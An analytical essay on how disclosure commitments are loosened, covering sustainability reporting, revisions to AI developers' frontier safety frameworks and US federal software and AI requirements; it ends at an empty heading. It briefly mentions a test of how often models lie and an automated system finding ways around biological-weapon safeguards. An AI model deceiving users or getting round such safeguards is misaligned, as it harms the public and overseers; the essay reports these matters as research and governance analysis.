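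Politics may have done more lasting damage by making it harder to tell why a company doesn't report. In 2023, readers might reasonably have suspected that a large company without a sustainability report had poor results. By late 2025, such a company might have stayed silent only because its lawyers were worried about politics in Washington. Companies with poor results can therefore avoid suspicion by not reporting, as long as enough respectable companies don't report either.

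### What compulsory reporting in Europe changed

The European Union had meanwhile made sustainability reporting compulsory. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was eventually supposed to cover about 50,000 companies. The first of them reported in 2025 for 2024. They had to follow common standards and have an auditor check their reports, whereas companies reporting voluntarily can choose their subjects and methods.

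The directive seems to have influenced companies it did not yet cover. Orrick suggested that large US companies were adopting the Global Reporting Initiative's standards partly because these resemble the European ones, and that some had moved staff from voluntary reporting to preparing for the new rules in Europe and California. A law can therefore make voluntary reports more thorough while also drawing away the few employees who work on them.

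The EU soon cut the directive back. In April 2025 it deferred reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. In December negotiators agreed to weaken the directive by limiting it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which released most of the 50,000 companies. Companies had made the familiar complaint about cost, and governments worried about competitiveness. Most of the companies had not yet published a report when these complaints were made, so there was little evidence of what the reports were worth.

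The American figures are harder to interpret because US companies lost a reason to prepare for European rules in the same months that they gained a reason to avoid attention at home. A count of reports doesn't show how much each change mattered.

### Other explanations for a fall

The number of reports, or a score based on them, can fall without companies becoming more secretive. One possible reason is saturation. Once 99% of the companies in an index report, growth has to stop, and the number of new reporters falls towards zero even if every existing one continues. This probably explains much of the slowdown in first-time reports on government data requests after 2015. Saturation can't explain why the Russell 3000 total fell by 295, because it only stops a total from rising.

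When two companies that both report merge, the number of reporting companies falls by one, but the public may lose no information. The number also falls by one when a company that doesn't report buys one that does, but in that case the figures for millions of customers may disappear. Researchers can tell these cases apart by tracking customers or factories instead of company names. Mergers are unlikely to explain most of the fall in 2025 because the Russell 3000 replaces companies that leave, although the replacements are often small and less likely to report.

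Changes in measurement can be just as misleading. The same researchers, counting the same kind of report, found an apparent fall of 48% in their half-year count and 17% in their full-year count. Harder questions and a different set of companies produced much of the apparent fall in AI developers' transparency scores between 2024 and 2025. The remedy is to score the same companies on the same questions in both years, and to publish the old and new versions side by side when the questions have to change.

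Replacement by law is the hardest explanation to test. A company may stop its voluntary report because a compulsory one now covers the same facts, in which case readers lose little and the facts may now be audited. Orrick found that 16% of reports came out earlier in 2025 than in 2024, and thought some companies might be starting to combine them with their annual reports. A survey that counts only separate documents with "sustainability" in the title would record some of these companies as having stopped. To test the explanation, researchers would have to list individual facts, such as a company's total emissions, and look for each one in every document the company publishes. This would also show where a law covers only part of what the voluntary report contained. For example, the EU's rules on content moderation cover only part of what voluntary reports contained about government data requests.

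None of these explanations covers the whole fall in sustainability reports, so some of it was probably a true decline. It is less clear whether readers' loss of interest or companies' fear of legal trouble contributed more. In the first half of 2025, the number of reports from S&P 500 companies fell by 38% in both retail and software but rose among food and beverage companies. A general loss of interest among investors should have affected all three industries, which suggests that particular risks or costs mattered more. However, each group had only 30 to 38 companies, and some of the missing reports were merely late. Asking the companies that stopped would provide better evidence, as would watching whether they start again when the legal risk falls or only when another scandal renews interest in the reports.

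## AI developers' safety frameworks from version to version

A loosened safety framework is harder to notice than a missing report, because the company still has a framework on its website, usually with a higher version number. Readers have to compare two long documents to find out what the company no longer promises. AI developers have revised their frameworks often enough since 2023 for researchers to make that comparison.

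### What a framework contains

A framework is a set of conditional promises. If a model can do something dangerous, the developer will protect it in a certain way or hold it back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks, most of which have the same four parts. OpenAI's April 2025 rule on biological and chemical weapons is a typical example:

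| Part | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Evaluation | Tests meant to find out whether the model has reached the threshold |
| Safeguard | Measures against misuse, and security to stop thieves copying the model |
| Consequence | OpenAI does not release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

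All twelve frameworks describe safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds. Most thresholds describe an ability in words, so someone at the company has to decide whether test results amount to "meaningful help". Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### The Seoul summit

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a framework. Four more joined later.

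AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which gave the companies until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They also promised to publish updates explaining any later changes of approach and the reasons for them. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, so it largely decided how demanding its promise would be.

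The deadline had an effect, with seven of the twelve developers releasing their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, according to the dates Zhu collected. But METR's December 2025 list lacks six of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and IBM, which had the best score for transparency about its models. The commitments were voluntary and included no penalty for missing the deadline.

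Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting practices already in use at other companies. The standards of nuclear power may be harsh for such a new practice, as the researchers partly concede.

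### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework on 15 April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a new clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

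One reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience its customers. Critics worried about what happens when several companies reason this way. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the "race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions.

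Clauses that let a developer relax its protections when a rival's are weaker could plausibly lead several developers to weaken theirs in turn. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak protections and a second relaxes its own to match. A third developer with a similar clause can then cite two rivals to justify doing the same, and none of the three has a clause requiring it to restore its protections if the first one improves.

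The same revision dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tests for before release. OpenAI said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it was sensible because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

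Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. He was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu's comparison supports him on the word "quietly". OpenAI's list of twelve changes included the competitor clause but left out the new provision on fine-tuned models. OpenAI also didn't list the replacement of its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation.

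### Anthropic narrows its protection against theft

Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. One part, the security standard, covers theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run the model without its maker's safeguards.

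On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote listing who its security did not have to stop from stealing model weights. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that stolen weights added little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, the main threat at that security level.

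Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Critics asked whether the company would have met the standard without the amendment. They also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access. Defences against insiders also help against outsiders, they added, because criminals often break into a company through an employee's account. One reply was that a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer, so a late change can reflect honest judgement.

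That may be what happened here, but outsiders could not tell, and the timing was bad. Anthropic did publish a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, so critics could find the change within days and argue about it. They could find OpenAI's unlisted changes only by comparing the versions themselves.

### Lost numbers and a lost promise at DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, contained the vaguer threshold for AI-accelerated research, without the doubling or the baseline years. The new threshold is also narrower because it covers only a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress, while the old one covered a model that "can or has been used" to do so. A developer could therefore have a model with the ability and not count it as meeting the threshold until the acceleration had happened.

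Zhu found no explanation of these edits in DeepMind's announcement. The change counts as a weakening because the baseline years were part of the rule. The old text gave the doubling only as an example, and Zhu's coding rules treat the loss of an example as immaterial if the rule stays the same. DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it allowed itself to consider how much risk its models added beyond that already posed by competitors' models. But this version also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

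In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework promising that outsiders would test its safeguards by attacking them. The final version, in August, no longer committed xAI to using outsiders. In June 2026 xAI also dropped its rule that it would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty. That threshold was very lenient, but anyone with access to the model could check whether it was met. Instead, xAI said it would decide whether risks were acceptable using criteria that include a "margin of security".

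xAI has published no reasons for any of this. Zhu looked for a changelog, post or statement about each of its four revisions and found none. xAI could fairly say that a draft is not a promise, but readers had no other framework from the company to rely on for six months.

### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, softened the commitment. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The changelog nevertheless described the update as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate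 safeguards. The new version did keep a narrower promise to pause training of models as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix keeps three promises that depend on competitors:

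| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
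| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The third promise can raise safety standards, which OpenAI's clause cannot. But Anthropic has not promised to delay anything if several companies are close together and one is careless, which is the situation people worry about most.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider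 in a personal capacity, said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader questioned whether the old promise to delay had depended on other developers delaying too. The reader quoted an earlier essay on if-then commitments, which said that a developer would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready, and thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

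The collective action argument is serious, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could already revise the policy, so it could have kept the promise until a pause was about to put a careless rival ahead. By the test that the password rules passed, Anthropic had a replacement for the old requirement but little evidence that the requirement had failed.

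### Zhu's comparison of twelve revisions

These examples are the ones people noticed. To compare the frameworks systematically, Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, nine companion documents and every account the companies gave of their revisions. Some files had changed without a new version number. In one, Meta had reworded the scope so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

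Seven developers had revised their frameworks, giving 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full, matching every commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one, classifying what happened to it and listing new commitments.

The next step was to ask whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was "announced". If the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject without the direction, the change was "partly announced". If the account contained neither, the change was "silent". Anthropic's revision from 2.2 to 3.0 had 86 material changes:

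| Status | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | The end of the unilateral pause |
| Partly announced | 31 | Anthropic stated how often it would publish risk reports, but not that it had dropped its old trigger for a full assessment, a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Silent | 27 | The end of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes missing from the company's account. The strict rate includes both silent and partly announced changes, giving (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%. The lenient rate includes only silent changes, giving 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. Across the eight pairs for which the company had published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

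Although Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company had loosened its commitments, it did not list the changes. DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the lowest strict rate, 48%. Companies that published more separate items tended to have lower rates, though eight pairs are too few to be sure.

Zhu also traced Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which the company had published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, making it more complete than the accompanying prose, which left out one change and gave only the general subject of another. Anthropic had said that its two main updates did not significantly change the policy's substance.

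The average silent revision rate excludes xAI, the least communicative developer. xAI's four revisions contained 88 material changes, but the rate can't be calculated for a company that gives no account of its changes.

### What the 75% figure leaves out

The study's most striking result is that 75% of traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. "Traced" means that the commitment already existed in the earlier version, so the figure excludes 173 additions. The table of results allows two other calculations from the same 230 weakenings:

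| Question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When a company changed an existing commitment, how often did it weaken it? | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| How many of all changes, including additions, were weakenings? | 230 of 480 | 48% |
| How many of all existing commitments did a revision weaken? | 230 of 536 | 43% |

(The table adds up to 307 traced changes, one more than the text gives, which makes no practical difference.)

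The 75% figure is the right one for someone who relied on an old promise and wants to know whether a change to it is more likely to weaken or strengthen it. Companies left about as many promises alone as they weakened, so they weakened less than three-quarters of the total. The 48% figure represents a whole revision more fairly, but it treats any new sentence as making up for a lost one. A third of the additions came from one document, Meta's 2026 framework. The count for Naver, a South Korean company, is also too high, because its first framework was public only as a summary in English.

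None of these figures weights changes by importance. The end of Anthropic's pause counts as one change, and so does Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. A change can also sound worse than it is. Meta's changelog records that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the old version also required Meta to work on reducing the risk to moderate, and the new one still forbids release unless strong evidence shows that safeguards have reduced it to that level.

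Zhu's rules lean towards finding weakenings, because they count as weakenings 54 changes that strengthened a framework in some ways and weakened it in others. Leaving out those changes lowers the 75% figure to 70%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu decided 244 of the 710 entries. Later checks also used Claude models, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic's models were therefore judging Anthropic's policy, which is slightly awkward, but there is no sign that they coded it leniently. Excluding Anthropic lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

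The larger uncertainty is over what counts as announcing a change. When Zhu re-examined the entries on which different runs disagreed, the share of changes that companies didn't mention at all (the lenient rate) fell from 53% to 30%, while the share they didn't state clearly (the strict rate) fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies fail to state most changes clearly is therefore fairly solid, but the 30% figure depends heavily on how generously one reads vague sentences.

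Finally, the study compares texts, so it can't show what companies did. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its framework extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Zhu's method can record that the interval changed, but not whether the tests got better.

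### Why companies leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations, both from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan developed the first, "structural secrecy", in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, each specialist sees their own part of the work and nobody sees the whole. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make, and dozens of smaller changes go unmentioned without anyone deciding to hide them.

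The second is decoupling, where an organisation displays one thing and does another. Such an organisation would tend to publicise a new safety report and keep quiet about a promise it had weakened.

Under the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. Structural secrecy does not explain why weakenings would go unidentified more often. Zhu concludes that the pattern fits decoupling, but makes no claim about anyone's intentions.

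The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Under the lenient measure, companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely unmentioned, so the gap almost disappears. But with weakenings, they more often mentioned the subject without saying whether the requirement had become stricter or looser, as Microsoft did when it wrote of "adjusting the update cadence". That could be public relations, or it could be how people naturally summarise, since "we added outside review" is easier to write than a list of everything a new approach replaced. Drafts and internal messages would help to show which, but only the companies have them.

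A company could remove most of the doubt by listing each material change and saying whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. The European and Californian rules on explaining revisions do not clearly require this. Anthropic's companion document for legal compliance has an itemised changelog, but the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its hosting website, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

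### Where frameworks became stronger

Companies strengthened 77 existing commitments in the twelve revisions. DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, strengthened ten and weakened six. Meta's second version strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added many new ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It also required outside review of any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Two months later, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These additions give outsiders more information, which the old pause promise did little to provide. They are also easier to keep than that promise, because publishing a report costs far less than stopping work on a model.

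The roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

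Legal requirements can lead companies to strengthen or weaken their voluntary commitments. Microsoft, for example, moved its discussions from every six months to once a year, explaining that this brought the schedule into line with "regulatory obligations". The legal minimum gave it a reason to do less than it had volunteered to do.

### Anthropic meets a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic put one of its most important thresholds into effect. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before, and if it is plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's policy was still at version 3.4 in early December.

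Anthropic has revised this definition more than once. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. Redefining a threshold shortly before reaching it invites suspicion, but the current definition at least lets Anthropic act on a forecast, while DeepMind's applies only after the acceleration has happened.

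The August report put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, updated its position in filings to the US securities regulator. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model itself had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about a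 trend. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Acting on a forecast is sensible, since by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish some material, including forecasts for future models.

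Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause if it reached a new danger level without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, the company plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI search them for threats, pursue ambitious security research, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish its progress for outside review.

The promises about competitors could still require Anthropic to delay. In version 3.0, these promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined by the same doubling of progress. Whether they apply now depends partly on whether the forecast in the threshold counts as having such a model "imminently", and partly on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

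## US federal requirements for software and AI, 2021 to 2026

Executive orders direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so a president can revise one, or revoke a predecessor's, almost as easily as a company can revise its safety framework. Between 2021 and 2025 the US government used executive orders to impose security requirements on its software suppliers and reporting requirements on AI developers. It had withdrawn both by early 2026, but within months it was controlling AI developers again by other means.

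### A signature before the sale

In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Customers trusted the update because it came from SolarWinds, and the hackers used it to break into about nine federal agencies. President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021 was a direct response to SolarWinds and similar incidents, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The requirement that grew out of it went through these stages:

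| Date | What a supplier had to sign | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Nothing yet | Biden, after SolarWinds |
| September 2022 | A statement that it followed NIST's practices | The budget office, to carry out Biden's order |
| June 2023 | The same, but later and for fewer products | Trade groups had asked for more time |
| March 2024 | A standard form covering four areas of practice | Industry had asked for some of the softer wording |
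| January 2025 | The form, with supporting evidence to follow | Biden's outgoing administration |
| June 2025 | The form alone | President Trump |
| January 2026 | Nothing, unless an agency asks | Trump's budget office |

In the 2021 order (Federal Register, 2021), Biden told NIST to identify practices for developing software securely and told the White House budget office to make agencies comply with NIST's guidance. He also planned to change federal purchasing rules, after which agencies would remove noncompliant products from their main purchasing contracts. That would have given suppliers a strong commercial reason to comply, but the purchasing rules never changed.

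*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, required agencies to obtain a self-attestation before using new software or a major new version of existing software. In this signed statement, the supplier confirmed that it followed secure development practices. Agencies could also require an outside assessment of critical products, but the basic requirement involved no inspection. A supplier that didn't follow one of the practices could disclose this, explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan to comply. The agency could then still use the product.

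### Two days before the deadline

On the day Young issued her memo, the Alliance for Digital Innovation (2022) and other trade groups were already urging the Senate to remove a related proposal from the annual defence bill. The proposal concerned software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product.

In November the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, wrote to Young about the attestations. FedScoop's *Trade group calls on White House to clarify cybersecurity self-attestation proposals* reported that the council wanted a single form for all agencies, a later timetable and a trial run. It also wanted Young to discourage agencies from demanding technical evidence for now.

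The deadline for critical software was 11 June 2023. On 9 June Young postponed it until three months after the approval of a standard form, and allowed six months for all other software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, was still writing the form and did not release the final version until March 2024, so the deadlines slipped by about a year.

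*Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) also reduced the number of suppliers that had to sign statements, by exempting the makers of components inside a product and the makers of free software such as web browsers. Young reasoned, sensibly, that the maker of the finished product was best placed to secure it, and that agencies had no way to negotiate with the maker of a free browser. The update was stricter in one respect, because an agency that accepted a supplier's catch-up plan now also had to ask the budget office for an extension or stop using the software.

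### What the form committed a supplier to

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to sign. The signer declared that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently:

- built its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login, monitoring and encryption of sensitive data
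- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy
- kept records of where its code and components came from
- checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a process for dealing with them and let outsiders report them

The first item directly addressed the SolarWinds attack, since the hackers had tampered with the system that built Orion. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete and warned that a deliberately false statement could be a crime. A signature covered future versions of the product until the supplier told agencies that its practices had changed.

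CISA had softened the text between drafts. An earlier version required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign personally and to promise to notify "all impacted agencies" if the statement stopped being true. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, objected that a supplier can't know every agency that uses its product because agencies share software, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The objection was fair, and CISA changed the text to require suppliers to notify only agencies that had received the form.

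JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms* notes that CISA also added the words "to the greatest extent feasible" to suppliers' promise about records of where code came from. This edit is harder to defend, because a prosecutor trying to show that a supplier had lied would now have to show what had been feasible for that supplier.

### The checks that never started

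Under the 2022 and 2023 memos, nobody routinely checked whether suppliers' statements were true. Biden tried to change this on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. He wrote in *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) that some suppliers promise to follow security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities".

Biden wanted each supplier to send CISA a machine-readable attestation, some supporting evidence and a list of its civilian agency customers. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and compare a sample with the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming each supplier and product version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told its clients that misstatements could lead to prosecution under the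 False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from fraud.

CISA could not begin until the purchasing rules changed, and Biden had left changing them to officials who would soon work for Trump. In June 2025 Trump deleted the whole passage. GovWin's *Trump’s Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies* (2025) explained that suppliers still had to sign the form but would not have to prove anything.

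Trump's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025) kept NIST's work on secure software, including an update of its recommended practices. But it left out two steps in Biden's version that would have added the updated practices to the budget office's requirements and CISA's form. NIST could therefore improve its advice without suppliers having to attest that they follow the new version.

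Seven months later, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew both of Young's memos and made the form itself optional. Russell Vought held Young's former post, so he didn't need consent from anyone outside the administration. Agencies still had to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. They "may choose" to use the old form or to require a list of components in their contracts.

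### Whether the attestations were worth keeping

Vought argued that the requirement had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", kept agencies from designing checks that suited their needs, and failed to address insecure hardware. MeriTalk reported that Nick Polk, who led the budget office's work on federal cybersecurity, had already promised to remove "some very burdensome compliance requirements".

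The complaint about paperwork has some merit. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website before the attack, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company, alleging that it did not follow the practices the statement described. The commission dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether this was true. But an insecure company can clearly publish a reassuring statement, and the form's vague phrases made this easier.

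The burden on suppliers is harder to judge. Spending three hours on a form is trivial, even for a company with five engineers. Adopting secure practices and paying a lawyer to say whether it was safe to sign cost more, and a small supplier had fewer sales over which to spread those costs. Big vendors complained too, because they might have to sign for many products. But the government wanted to find suppliers without secure practices, so the cost of adopting them is a weak argument against the form.

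Ending the common form may also create work for suppliers, because each agency can now write its own questions. The law firm Crowell & Moring titled its note on the change *Software De-Simplified* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Suppliers had asked in 2022 for every agency to use the same form.

Supporters of the attestations could argue that signing gave a senior person a reason to ask the engineers awkward questions, and gave the government a statement to rely on in a fraud case. The second benefit is real but limited, because the government could already pursue suppliers for other false statements. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented the cybersecurity of products it sold to federal agencies, and those sales ended before CISA finished its attestation form.

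Neither side had much evidence on whether the attestations improved security. Young had told the budget office to start counting products that fell short by June 2024, but a count of missing practices would not have shown whether signing led anyone to adopt them. CISA's comparison of forms with evidence would have been a better test, but the Trump administration cancelled it and then called the requirement "unproven". The case for removing the requirement looks weak by the standard that NIST's password reversal met, because there was little evidence that the requirement had failed and its replacement depends on what each agency decides to do.

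### The AI commitments of July 2023

Biden's AI policy began with eight voluntary commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. Each promised to have people inside and outside the company test its models before release, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and publish reports on what its models could and couldn't do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

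Several of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on much the same subjects came into force, so the commitments did not end when the president changed. In March 2025 a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website, but Anthropic said it still stood by them.

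*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company can protect its weights well while saying little about how, so the 11 companies that scored zero may have kept their word, but an outsider could not tell. Scores also varied widely around the average, even though the companies had signed the same text, as one would expect when nobody sets a minimum or checks the results.

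### A duty to report large models

On 30 October 2023, Biden added a legal requirement that developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

A company training a model on 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total and reach the larger threshold in five million seconds, or about 58 days. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about a fifth of that threshold.

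A developer above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its safety test results and how it protected the model's weights. Biden did not require the model to pass the tests or the developer to get permission before releasing it. Officials therefore received information that the public could not see, along with some advance notice of new models.

Supporters of the reporting duty thought a government should know at least this much about a technology that might help people build weapons. Opponents thought the duty could grow into a licensing system and that the computing threshold measured the wrong thing. They had a point about the threshold, since developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. A fixed threshold would have missed a growing number of capable models each year unless officials kept lowering it, which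 Biden had allowed them to do.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

### Revocation and the revision of NIST's framework

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, it was one of 78 Biden actions he revoked that day, but he did not immediately touch the new cybersecurity order. The revocation ended the reporting duty for AI developers. The attestation requirement for software suppliers lasted another year, possibly because it had never been an election issue.

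NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023, after Congress told it to write one. The framework advises organisations on how to assign responsibility for AI and how to identify, measure and deal with its risks. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

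The January 2023 text was still current at the end of 2025. It recommends that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, so the instruction would change at least part of its substance, but not its advice on testing or security. Although the guidance is voluntary, some changes could have legal consequences, because a Texas law gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's supplement on generative AI. NIST staff could change the terms of that defence by revising the supplement, without a vote in Texas.

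### How controls returned in 2026

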